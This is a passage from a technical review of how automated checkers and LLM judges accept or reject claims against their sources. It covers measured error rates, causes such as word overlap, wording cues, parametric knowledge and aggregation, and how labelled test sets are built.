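
- **Traceable:** a result file gives the value for the right experiment, metric and model.
- **Wrong source:** the value occurs only for something else, such as another run or a standard deviation in place of a mean.
- **Not found:** no entry in the available files supports the value.
- **Not a claim:** the number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or an extraction error.

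For each number, the labelers had the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the files, and they could open other files. They did not know what any checker had decided. Without the 45 items that were not claims, the set has 158 traceable claims, 47 claims from the wrong source and 6 claims that were not found.

One annotator labelled all the claims, and a second independently labelled 48 of them. Their kappa was originally 0.75. It rose to 0.89, with 93.8% agreement, after the first annotator revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the old labels, five changed, all towards "wrong source". Some of the claims labelled traceable may therefore be unsupported, which would make a lenient checker look better than it is.

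Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared three ways of checking the numbers. The simplest accepts a number if the same value appears anywhere in the result files. Their own strict checker, a fixed program without a language model, also requires the words around the number in the paper to match the labels attached to the value in the file. This match must be better than it would be for slightly altered values. The third method gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the passage and the same three entries.

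| Method | Accepts, of 158 traceable claims | Accepts, of 53 other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 158 (100%) | 50 (94%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 (95%) | 19 (36%) |
| Strict checker | 78 (49%) | 7 (13%) |

All 19 unsupported claims that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted used a real value from the wrong experiment, metric or run. It accepted 40% of the claims with this kind of error and none of the six whose value had no source. Because the test included only 53 unsupported claims, the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate is wide, at about 24% to 49%. The interval would be wider still if it accounted for several claims coming from the same paper.

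Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly lenient here, but it had the best balanced accuracy of the three, at about 80% against 68% for the strict checker and 53% for value matching. The strict checker errs in the other direction, rejecting half of the traceable claims in the sample, or about 65% after correcting for the sample's deliberate oversampling of claims it accepts. Someone who treated its rejections as evidence of false reporting would usually be wrong, since 19 of the 31 claims it did not accept in the second batch of labels were traceable.

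### Citation judges that reject too much

In the citation test by Leung and colleagues, the main problem was false rejection. Their eight judges caught most of the deliberate errors but wrongly rejected 18% to 47% of the supported claims.

The false acceptance rates follow from other published figures. The base rate was 18.4%, so about 115 of the 624 citations supported their claims and 509 did not. Rearranging the formula for F1 on the accepted class gives

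FA = 2CA × (1/F1 − 1) − FR

GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18.3% of the supported claims, or 21, and so correctly accepted 94. With its F1 of 0.671,

FA = 2 × 94 × (1/0.671 − 1) − 21 ≈ 71

and 71 of 509 is 14%. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B, with 54 false rejections and an F1 of 0.649, gives 12 false acceptances, or 2%. For the other six judges, the published kappa can stand in for the false rejection rate, because F1, kappa and the base rate together determine all four counts. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

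| Judge | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Pass-rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | 14% | +8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19% | 10% | +4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 3% | −4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33% | 5% | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 3% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 2% | −7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 2% | −7 |

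Every judge in the table has a higher TNR than TPR, the reverse of the pattern in the programming study. Even the most lenient judge, GPT-5.4-mini, rejected 86% of the unsupported claims.

These results rely on a single report, and they may also understate any leniency that language models share. The gold labels began as verdicts from six language models, two of which (GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6) were among the eight judges under test. A person then reviewed every label and settled the 115 support decisions on which the six models disagreed. But if all six wrongly accepted a claim and the reviewer missed the error, the gold label would be "supported", and a judge that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

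Many of the unsupported claims were also not deliberate errors. Leung and colleagues edited about 60% of the claims, which leaves roughly 250 unedited. Only 115 claims in total are supported, so at least about 135 of the unedited ones must be labelled unsupported. (Elsewhere they say they left most claims unedited, which would make this number higher.) The high detection rates for deliberate errors don't measure how well the judges handled these unedited claims, although the false acceptance rates in the table include them.

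### Small trained checkers

Small checkers trained for the task also range from very lenient to very strict. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five checkers on 208 human-labeled pairs, each with a scientific claim and a passage.

| Checker | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations | 90% | 54% |
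| The citation judge from OpenScholar, a literature-review system | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, a small NLI model | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore-3B accepts nearly half of the unsupported claims, while DeBERTa rejects three quarters of the supported ones. Yet the two are almost equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90. GPT-4o's AUC is 0.87, and the confidence intervals overlap. The three checkers therefore differ in leniency mostly because of where their thresholds are set, which a developer could change.

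The threshold has a large effect on published results. When Goo and colleagues ran all five checkers on the same cited answers from AI research systems, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They attribute much of the increase to false rejections by the stricter checkers. The checkers also disagreed about which citations were unsupported. Of those that one checker rejected, another accepted 60% to 80%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the effect of the threshold doesn't depend on the model's age.

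Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, found similar variation among general language models. They gave each model a text and its source document, and asked it to name the type of error in the text or report that there was none. GPT-4o passed 85% of the error-free texts, but the newer GPT-5 passed only 41%. The two checkers that Bai and colleagues trained themselves passed 88% and 89%, but they had an advantage because their training data came from the same process that produced the test.

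GPT-5 does not seem to be worse at telling good texts from bad. On FRANK, an older set of labelled summaries, its balanced accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and 77.2% for one of the trained checkers. It may just have been stricter. *InFi-Check* credits a model for rejecting a faulty text only if the model also names the right type of error, so its scores on faulty texts are not TNRs and cannot confirm that GPT-5 was stricter.

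Some validation studies do not measure leniency. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, an expert reviewed equal numbers of claims that an LLM judge had called supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. The expert agreed with 87.9% to 93.9% of the verdicts in the supported and insufficient classes. This shows roughly how often the judge is right when it accepts a claim, but not what share of unsupported claims it accepts.

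### Does the kind of claim matter?

The most direct explanation for these differences is that some unsupported claims are much harder to reject than others. Several studies kept the checker or the type of checker the same and still found large differences between kinds of claim.

Claims that add something to the source seem to be harder for checkers to reject than claims that contradict it. *JuryProbe* (2026), a study of panels of LLM judges, includes a test in which the reference text omits the false material in a claim rather than contradicting it. A panel with access to the reference accepted all 300 clean claims, but also 42 of the 300 corrupted ones, a false acceptance rate of 14%. An earlier version of the paper reported a rate of zero, but that figure came from a simulation that used the gold labels in place of the panel's verdicts.

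Checkers also miss more unsupported claims when the passage is on the right topic. Goo and colleagues set a threshold for AttrScore-3B that caught 90% of unsupported claims when the passage was a different extract from the same research paper. The same checker and threshold caught only 37% of claims that people had labelled unsupported by a closely related passage.

Errors that a language model makes on request may be easier to detect than its ordinary ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector for unsupported content on three datasets. Its F1 was 99.6% on a set where a model had been told to invent things, but 66% to 69% on two sets of naturally occurring errors. The sets also differ in how common errors are, but this can't account for much of the gap. If the detector made mistakes at the rates implied by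 its result on the first set, its F1 would still be about 99% on the other two.

Checkers can also miss small numerical differences. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave LLM judges research claims with 553 planted faults, along with the recorded evidence. A plain judge found 61.8% of the faults and a judge with a calculator found 57.7%, while a fixed program designed for such claims found them all. In one case, the plain judge accepted a mismatch between 84.75 and 84.77. Neither judge raised a false alarm on 19 valid claims, but with so few claims, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is still about 15%.

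A checker's acceptance rate also depends on the kind of supported claim it is given. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) used two small language models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, to decide which new facts another model should learn. When a trusted source supported a new fact, the two judges accepted 99% and 65% of the claims. When the source supported a correction to the judges' existing knowledge, they accepted only 30% and 40%, although the prompt stated that the source was correct. A test made up of such corrections would make both judges look very strict.

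### Model, rubric and gold labels

Leung and colleagues gave all eight judges the same prompt and the same claims, so the differences in leniency come from the choice of model. Among the Anthropic and Google judges, the smallest model was the most lenient. But GPT-OSS-120B was the cheapest of the eight and one of the two strictest, so a low price doesn't reliably indicate leniency.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had two judges apply the same rubric for research integrity to 30 submissions, each a whole research paper. GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's official judge, passed 6 of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. The judges ran in different software, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody checked the disputed decisions by hand either, so it isn't clear whether Claude Opus 5.5 was too lenient or GPT-6 Astra too strict.

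The evidence about rubrics is weaker, because none of these studies changed only the instructions. Still, the strict results come from prompts with explicit rules for rejection, which suggests that such rules may make judges stricter. Leung and colleagues told their judges to fail any claim whose facts were contradicted, missing or unverifiable. Zhang and colleagues told their judge for clinical answers, which also erred towards strictness, to choose the lower of two labels in close cases. Jain and colleagues asked only whether each piece of feedback accurately addressed the student's mistake.

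A checker can also look lenient because the gold labels are wrong. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on 6,742 pairs of an answer sentence and a cited passage. GPT-4o found full support in 46% of the pairs and no support in 18%, while the human judges found full support in 41% and no support in 35%. By the human labels, GPT-4o was lenient, especially if partial support counts as a pass. But another person who reassessed 537 pairs agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original judges (0.07). Both kappas are low, so this doesn't prove GPT-4o right, but some of its apparent leniency may come from the original judges' mistakes.

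### The same checker can be lenient or strict

Even if a checker's TPR and TNR stay the same, the base rate determines whether it accepts too many claims overall. False acceptances and false rejections are equally common when the base rate is

b* = (1 − TNR) / ((1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR))

The checker accepts more claims than it should when the share of supported claims is below the balance point b*, and fewer when the share is above it. The table gives b* for some of the checkers above.

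| Checker | Task | TPR | TNR | Balance point b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge of the 14 | programming feedback | 96% | 25% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | numbers in papers | 95% | 64% | 88% |
| AttrScore-3B | scientific claims | 90% | 54% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | web citations | 82% | 86% | 43% |
| Strict checker of Alfaqeeh and colleagues | numbers in papers | 49% | 87% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | scientific claims | 46% | 92% | 13% |
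| GPT-OSS-120B | web citations | 53% | 98% | 5% |

GPT-5.4-mini accepted too many claims in Leung and colleagues' test, where only 18.4% were supported. If 92.5% had been supported and its error rates had stayed the same, its acceptance rate would have been about 16 percentage points too low. By contrast, at almost any base rate, the typical judge of programming feedback would accept too much and GPT-OSS-120B would accept too little.

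Support checkers are therefore not always too lenient. Recent language models can reject too many supported claims when the prompt tells them to fail claims with missing evidence. But checkers still often accept unsupported claims that closely resemble something in the source, such as a claim that uses a real number from the wrong experiment, and using a newer model does not remove the problem. To find out which error is more common, a developer has to measure both error rates on the kinds of claim the checker will be used for.

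## Why does a checker accept a claim the source does not support?

A checker may accept an unsupported claim because the claim shares words with the source, because the model learned the claim from its training data, or because the checker could only answer yes or no. Fixing one cause may not fix the others, so a developer needs to know which one led to the error. Much of the early evidence comes from NLI research, where the source is called a "premise" and the claim a "hypothesis".

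### Matching words instead of meaning

Supported claims usually share many words with their source, so a model can do well in training by accepting any claim whose words appear in the source. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect this shortcut. In one example, the source is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the claim is "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the claim appears in the source, but the claim reverses who paid whom.

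HANS covers three versions of the shortcut:

- **Lexical overlap:** accept any claim made up of words from the source, as in the example above.
- **Subsequence:** accept any unbroken run of words from the source. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not support "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** accept any complete grammatical unit. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not support "The artist slept".

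For each version of the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in total. They also chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject a claim just because it sounded odd.

They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI (MNLI), a collection of about 393,000 labelled pairs. The best, an early pretrained language model called BERT, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four accepted nearly every supported claim but rejected less than 10% of the unsupported claims in most categories. BERT rejected none of the claims that swapped subject and object. The difficulty of the sentences does not explain this gap, because crowd workers were right on 75% of the supported claims and 77% of the unsupported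 ones, and three linguists averaged 97%.

HANS sentences are artificial and BERT is old, so these rates are weak evidence about current checkers. Larger language models have shown a related shortcut. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on pairs of short sentences about the same two things. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" supports "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the other way round. The supported claim also has the more common wording, because general wording tends to be more common than specific wording. A model can get many such pairs right by preferring the common wording. The three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept an unsupported claim when its wording was more common than the source's. The same bias presumably makes a model reject some supported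 claims with rare wording.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for shortcuts in six checkers for summaries, including SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. They trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confident and right, and hard if it was confident and wrong. All six checkers had their highest AUC on the easy summaries and did poorly on the hard ones.

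We would expect this pattern from checkers that rely on surface features, but wrong gold labels would produce a similar one. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong at random and the classifier gives the true answer 80% of the time. Mislabelled items would then make up about 17% of the items the classifier appears to get wrong, so even a perfect checker would score lower on those items than on the rest.

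Another of their experiments avoids most of this problem by comparing versions of the same summary. Ramprasad and Wallace started with summaries that people had labelled as inconsistent with the source and had then minimally corrected. They also had GPT-4 rewrite summaries in ways meant to leave the facts unchanged, for example by paraphrasing or simplifying them. A good checker should raise its score for the correction and barely react to the rewrite. GPT-4o-mini did so consistently, but SummaC, AlignScore and a third checker, UniEval, were too sensitive to the rewrites. For some checkers, a harmless rewrite changed the score more than a real correction. MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered their scores when a rewrite added negations without changing the meaning, so attention to surface wording can cause false rejections too. (GPT-4 may have introduced a few real errors, although Ramprasad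 and Wallace think this was rare.)

Recent language models seem to make a subtler version of the same mistake. The unsupported numbers that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study were all real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The model is unlikely to have learned these results in training. It more likely found a matching value and did not check closely enough what the value measured.

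### Training examples that are too easy

Training on MNLI does little to correct a model that relies on word matching. Among the training claims made up entirely of words from the source, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that were supported and only 261 that were not, so a model that accepts every such claim is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the source contains a negation that the claim leaves out, as with the source "I don't care" and the claim "I care". A model that also learned a rule for negation could get these right, raising its accuracy on such claims to 95% without using word order.

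*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar imbalance in SNLI, an older collection. There, 8.8% of supported claims consist entirely of words from the source, compared with 0.2% of the others. Crowd workers wrote the claims and probably produced many of the supported ones by deleting words from the source.

To test whether the training data caused the false acceptances, McCoy and colleagues retrained the same four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs in the style of HANS, an increase of about 8%. The models then generally did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order and so could not learn some of the distinctions. Since only the training data had changed, this is strong evidence that easy examples were a main cause of the false acceptances. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test went from 84.1%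 to 84.4%, so someone looking only at that score would hardly have noticed the flaw or the repair.

McCoy and colleagues also held some templates back from training to test whether the models had only memorised them. BERT handled several of the unseen types well, but it rejected every supported claim of one type, where the source is a passive sentence such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the claim is "The actor advised the lawyer". BERT may have learned to reject any claim that follows a passive sentence, because the added training data still included many passive sentences that did not support their claims. Adding unbalanced harder examples can thus replace false acceptances with false rejections.

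A developer who trains a source-support checker using claims paired with random passages as the unsupported examples will mostly teach it to notice a change of topic. The MiniCheck procedure avoids this by removing one sentence needed to support the claim and leaving the rest of the passage in place.

### Deciding from the claim alone

A checker can also reach a verdict without using the source if the wording of the claim reveals the label. For SNLI, for example, crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote three claims: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Under time pressure, many seem to have used the same tricks. They made a true claim by replacing "dog" with "animal", a possible one by adding a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and a false one by adding "not" or "nobody". The example in the workers' instructions used some of these tricks, so it may have encouraged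 them.

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the claims and labels, without the sources. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test claims, while always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On MNLI it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues repeated the test on ten collections in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their claim-only model beat the most-common-label baseline on six collections, but not on the other four. The largest gain was on SNLI. On one collection of automatically generated pairs, the claim-only model scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that read both texts.

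These results show that the cues exist, but not that an ordinary checker relies on them when it also has the source. Gururangan and colleagues therefore tested three strong NLI models, which read both texts, separately on the claims their classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. The best of the three scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of this difference may arise because the second group is harder in other ways.

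Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) designed a cleaner test for fact-checking in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. They began with *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a widely used collection of 185,445 claims that annotators created by altering sentences from Wikipedia. In its training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" are labelled "refuted". A version of BERT that was given only the claims chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

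Schuster and colleagues then took 239 pairs of a claim and a source and wrote an opposite version of each. Combining the old and new texts gives four pairs:

| | Source: Aristotle joined Plato's Academy in Athens | Source: Aristotle never visited Athens |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Aristotle spent time in Athens | supported | refuted |
| Claim: Aristotle did not visit Athens | refuted | supported |

Each claim appears once with each label, so a checker that ignores the source can score only 50% on the full set. On the pairs with new text, the leading FEVER checker scored 58.7%, down from 81.8% on ordinary FEVER items. Schuster and colleagues chose the 239 starting pairs from those this checker had judged correctly, which may have exaggerated its drop. But a BERT model that was not used in the selection also dropped, from 86.2% to 58.3%.

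The test can't fully separate the effects of claim wording and parametric knowledge, because many of the new sources contain falsehoods. A model might reject "Aristotle did not visit Athens" because of the word "not" or because its training data included the facts of Aristotle's life. To find out how much knowledge contributes, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of a claim-only classifier. The version that started with word representations learned from a large body of text scored 57.3%. The version that started with random representations, which contain no knowledge, scored 54.1%. Most of the classifier's success therefore came from the phrasing of FEVER claims.

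Trained checkers can still use the source. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a RoBERTa model scored 61.5% on FEVER when given only the claims and 88.9% when also given the evidence. On Liar-Plus, another fact-checking collection, the claim-only version scored slightly higher than the full one (72.6% against 70.5% with two labels), but the second text in that collection does not contain real evidence.

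Cues in a claim's wording lead checkers to accept some unsupported claims and reject some supported ones. For example, a checker that associates negation with "refuted" will reject supported claims that contain "not" and too readily accept unsupported claims that contain no negation.

Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), claim-only classifiers also work on claims written by language models. A classifier trained on one model's claims did much better on other models' claims than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share writing habits. The MiniCheck procedure reduces the problem by pairing the same claim with both supporting and non-supporting passages.

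An ordinary test set may not reveal whether a correction for these cues has worked. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a model trained with less weight on examples that have obvious cues. Removing this correction changed the model's accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points. But SNLI's test claims contain the same cues as its training claims, so a model that uses them loses little accuracy on the test set.

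### Answering from the model's own knowledge

An LLM judge needs no labelled training set for the task, so it may never learn the quirks of SNLI or FEVER. But it can still decide from the claim alone if it already has the answer. To test this, McKenna and colleagues first asked each model, without a source, whether a claim was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in the source with a random one that fitted the same nouns, so that the source would no longer support the claim. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the claim that Bush is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

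When the source is replaced with a random one, almost every acceptance is an error. LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B and GPT-3.5 were respectively 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2 times as likely to wrongly accept a claim they had already called true as one they had not. The versions of LLaMA and PaLM tested had no training beyond predicting text, so the effect can't come only from later tuning to please users. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random sources happened to support their claims. This would inflate the ratios only if such matches were more common among the claims that the models called true.

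Ramprasad and Wallace studied the same problem with full documents. They used a collection of true claims from Wikipedia, each with an altered, false version. The collection also has two versions of the article, one for each claim. As an invented illustration, suppose the altered article states throughout that Marie Curie was born in Vienna:

| | Original article | Altered article |
|---|---|---|
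| Claim: Curie was born in Warsaw (true) | supported | unsupported |
| Claim: Curie was born in Vienna (false) | unsupported | supported |

A judge that used only the source would do equally well with the original and altered articles. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim higher than the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and 3.1% with the altered ones. The average difference between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also shrank with the altered articles, by more than chance would explain.

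The effect is therefore real but looks small, since GPT-4o-mini seldom preferred the unsupported claim even when the article contradicted well-known facts. However, the 3.1% figure covers only cases where the judge preferred the unsupported claim, and the false acceptance rate could be much higher. If the judge gave the supported claim 90 out of 100 and the unsupported one 85, the order would be correct, but at most thresholds it would accept both. On the other hand, an altered article may still contain traces of the original fact, which would give the true claim some support. GPT-4o-mini also dates from 2024, and a newer model might follow the source more closely or have more knowledge of its own to rely on.

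Parametric knowledge causes false rejections when the source contradicts it, as happened with the two small judges in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*. These errors are easy to see because the rejected claim is plainly in the source. False acceptances caused by parametric knowledge are harder to notice because the claim is often true. They may also be common in practice, because when a language model adds an unsourced statement from memory, a judge trained on much the same text will often have learned the same fact.

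### Going along with the text or the prompt

Language models sometimes agree with whatever view a user expresses, which is called sycophancy. A support checker might similarly accept a claim because the text or the prompt presents it as established. The evidence for this in support checking is limited, and some of it has a simpler explanation.

Ramprasad and Wallace tried to raise checkers' scores by adding empty phrases to summaries. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and chose "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary's content was in the document. Adding either one raised the scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by about 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly as much as a real correction. In one case, picked because it was striking, AlignScore's score for a claim about the release date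 of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76, which would turn a rejection into an acceptance at a threshold of 0.5.

The checkers had probably learned to associate this kind of wording with support, rather than responding to what it asserted. "The document discusses" asserts nothing, but it also raised scores. Without any summary, the phrases scored on average more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. The phrases had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, the only general language model in the test.

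A prompt's wording can also presume that the source supports the claim, as the example output in Jain and colleagues' programming study may have done. Zhang and colleagues provide a more direct example. When their judge found that a quotation covered only part of a clinical claim, they asked it to search the guideline sections for a passage that stated the missing part. For 316 of 345 such claims from Claude Opus 5 (91.6%), the judge returned a passage that a program confirmed was in the guideline word for word. The program did not check whether the passage established the missing part.

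This search raised Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. If a third of the passages it found did not fully support their claims, the second figure would be about 69%. To measure the effect of the presumption, one would have to compare this instruction with a neutral question on the same claims and sources. The opposite instruction, to find what is wrong with a claim, might well cause false rejections.

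An LLM judge might also be more lenient towards its own writing, which researchers call self-preference. Zhang and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because three judges labelled the same claims from 14 models, two of which were also judges. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found full support for 60.5% of its own claims, while GPT-5-mini found it for 55.6% of them. Self-preference could explain this gap, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also more generous than GPT-5-mini to the other 13 models, by an average of 1.9 points, and to the two Gemini models by 5.7 and 5.9 points. GPT-5-mini was slightly stricter on its own claims than DeepSeek-V4-Flash was, finding full support for 77.1% of them against 79.0%.

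Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of self-preference, and these figures are consistent with that, although an effect of two or three points could still be present. How strict each judge was overall mattered far more. The third judge, xAI's Grok 4.3, rated only 47.0% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's claims as fully supported.

Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing, may be weaker in support checking than in preference judging, where a model chooses the better of two answers. Style is a legitimate part of what makes an answer better, so a preference judge can favour its own answers for their style. A support checker's verdict should depend only on whether the source supports the claim. Findings about preference judging therefore don't establish how strong self-preference is in support checking, and a developer can't assume that it is absent.

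### Adding up pieces that do not belong together

Some false acceptances arise when a checker combines its partial results, even if each of those results is correct. Suppose a source describes two trials. Drug X lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg in 412 adults, and drug Y lowered it by 11 mmHg in 90 adults. The claim is that drug Y lowered blood pressure by 11 mmHg in a trial of 412 adults. A checker that splits the claim might produce two facts:

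1. A trial had 412 adults.
2. Drug Y lowered blood pressure by 11 mmHg.

The source supports both facts, so the checker accepts the claim. The error was in the connection between them, which the split removed. If the first fact had been "The trial of drug Y had 412 adults", the checker could have caught the error. The numbers from the wrong experiment in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study are similar, since each pairs a real value with a real experiment it does not belong to. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted many of them without formally splitting the claims, so a checker can make this kind of mistake without an aggregation rule.

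Taking the best match in the source creates another problem. In the basic version of SummaC, the score for a claim sentence j is the maximum of E_ij over all source sentences i. If someone adds more sentences to the source, the maximum can rise or stay the same, but it can never fall:

max over (old and new sentences) ≥ max over (old sentences)

If the source later states that the result for drug Y came from a faulty measuring device, a careful reader would no longer accept the claim, but the new sentence cannot lower the score. The same is true of AlignScore, as long as the added text leaves the existing chunks unchanged. The best-match rule also causes false rejections because it misses support spread over several sentences or chunks.

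Averaging over a summary can also hide an error. Ramprasad and Wallace took inconsistent summaries and added random sentences copied from the source, which were accurate but left the original error in place. Scores rose for all the checkers except GPT-4o-mini and QuestEval, which works by generating and answering questions. In many cases they rose by at least as much as they did for a real correction. In the earlier SummaC example, adding three copied sentences that each score 0.99 would raise the average from 0.67 to 0.83. That average correctly describes the longer summary, but anyone who uses it as a verdict on the whole text will be more likely to accept the false sentence.

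Averaging may not be the only reason for this result, since copied sentences also increase the word overlap between the summary and the source. Running the same checker once with the average sentence score and once with the lowest would show how much of the increase comes from averaging.

### Partial support and long sources

When a source supports most of a claim, a judge limited to "yes" and "no" has to decide how much is enough. This decision can determine nearly all of its false acceptances. Zhang and colleagues' judge labelled 645 claims from Claude Opus 5: 244 had full support, 399 had partial support, and 2 had none. Suppose that these labels are right and that a second judge, with only two labels, accepts all the fully supported claims and a share q of the partially supported ones. If it rejects the two claims without support, its false acceptance rate is

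399q / 401 ≈ q

With q at 25%, the second judge would accept 53% of all the claims instead of 38%, and would wrongly accept about a quarter of the unsupported ones. The source could still at least partly support every claim the judge accepted. If the gold labels counted partial support as enough, the same judge would have no false acceptances, and its rejections of the other 300 or so partially supported claims would all be false rejections.

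Most of the differences between claim and quotation were easy to overlook. Of the 401 claims without full support, 347 added a point missing from the quotation, 40 strengthened a recommendation, 9 widened the group of patients and 5 presented an association as a cause. Longer claims had more room for such additions. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59.3% of its claims under 25 words, but only 28.1% of those with 35 or more. In both groups, 98% or more of the claims had at least partial support.

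Even judges with a partial label use different thresholds for full, partial and no support. Given the same instructions and 645 claims, GPT-5-mini labeled 251 claims fully supported, while Grok 4.3 labeled 191 fully supported. Grok 4.3 also found no support for 28 claims, compared with 2 for each of the other judges.

A long source makes partial support harder to recognise. Suppose the first page of a trial report states that a drug lowered blood pressure in adults, and page 30 adds that the effect occurred only in people under 65. A checker that reads the report in chunks may never compare the claim with both statements at once. An LLM judge can read the whole report, but it may find the first statement, miss the second, and accept a claim about adults in general. It can also reject a supported claim because it missed the one sentence that supports it.

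The evidence that length itself causes these errors is fairly weak. Laban and colleagues' trouble with whole documents came from an older NLI model trained mostly on single sentences. Longer documents also tend to contain more passages that resemble the claim, which is a separate source of error. A better experiment would keep the relevant passages the same and add unrelated text around them.

### Telling the causes apart

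Since several of these causes can produce the same false acceptance, the best way to identify the one at work is to change one feature of the item and run the checker again. A good first step is to replace the source with an unrelated text. If the checker still accepts the claim, the original source was probably not the reason. If it now rejects the claim, something in the source or in the way the checker processed it must have contributed. Each result suggests different follow-up changes:

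| With an unrelated source | Next change | Likely cause if the checker now rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Still accepts | Replace the names in the claim with invented ones | Parametric knowledge |
| Still accepts | Keep the names and rephrase the claim | Cues in the claim's wording |
| Still accepts | Ask a neutral question in the prompt | A prompt that presumes support |
| Rejects | Restore the source and reword it to share fewer words with the claim | Word overlap |
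| Rejects | Restore the source and judge the claim whole against all relevant passages together | Aggregation |
| Rejects | Restore the source and offer a "partially supported" label | A forced yes or no |
| Rejects | Restore the source and cut it to the relevant sentences, including any qualification | Length of the source |

The first step can miss a judge's reliance on parametric knowledge. A judge may reject a claim because the source is unrelated, but still fill a small gap from memory when the source is on topic. An altered source like the ones Ramprasad and Wallace used tests for this better, because it stays on topic while contradicting what the model learned in training.

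One changed item proves little because an LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same input, which is why Zhang and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts. A developer would need to apply each change to many items, including supported claims, to make sure the change does not just make the checker reject more claims, supported or not. Finding out why a trained checker learned a shortcut takes a different experiment, such as retraining the same models on harder examples, as McCoy and colleagues did.

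## How is a labelled test set built, and how far can its labels be trusted?

TPR and TNR compare a checker's verdicts with gold labels, so a wrong label can make a correct verdict count as an error. Even careful people often mislabel pairs. For *MiniCheck*, three of the researchers independently labelled 80 of the synthetic training pairs, then settled their disagreements through discussion. On average, their first labels matched the final ones for only 85% of the pairs made by one method and 88% of those made by the other.

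### From sampled claims to gold labels

Suppose a hospital wants to test a checker that will screen patient leaflets written by a language model. It could build a test set in six steps:

1. Draw claims at random from leaflets that the model has actually written, and record which leaflet each claim comes from.
2. Save the exact source text for each claim. The annotators and the checker must both see this text and nothing else.
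3. Write down what counts as support, with examples of borderline cases.
4. Have two people label every claim separately, without seeing the checker's verdict.
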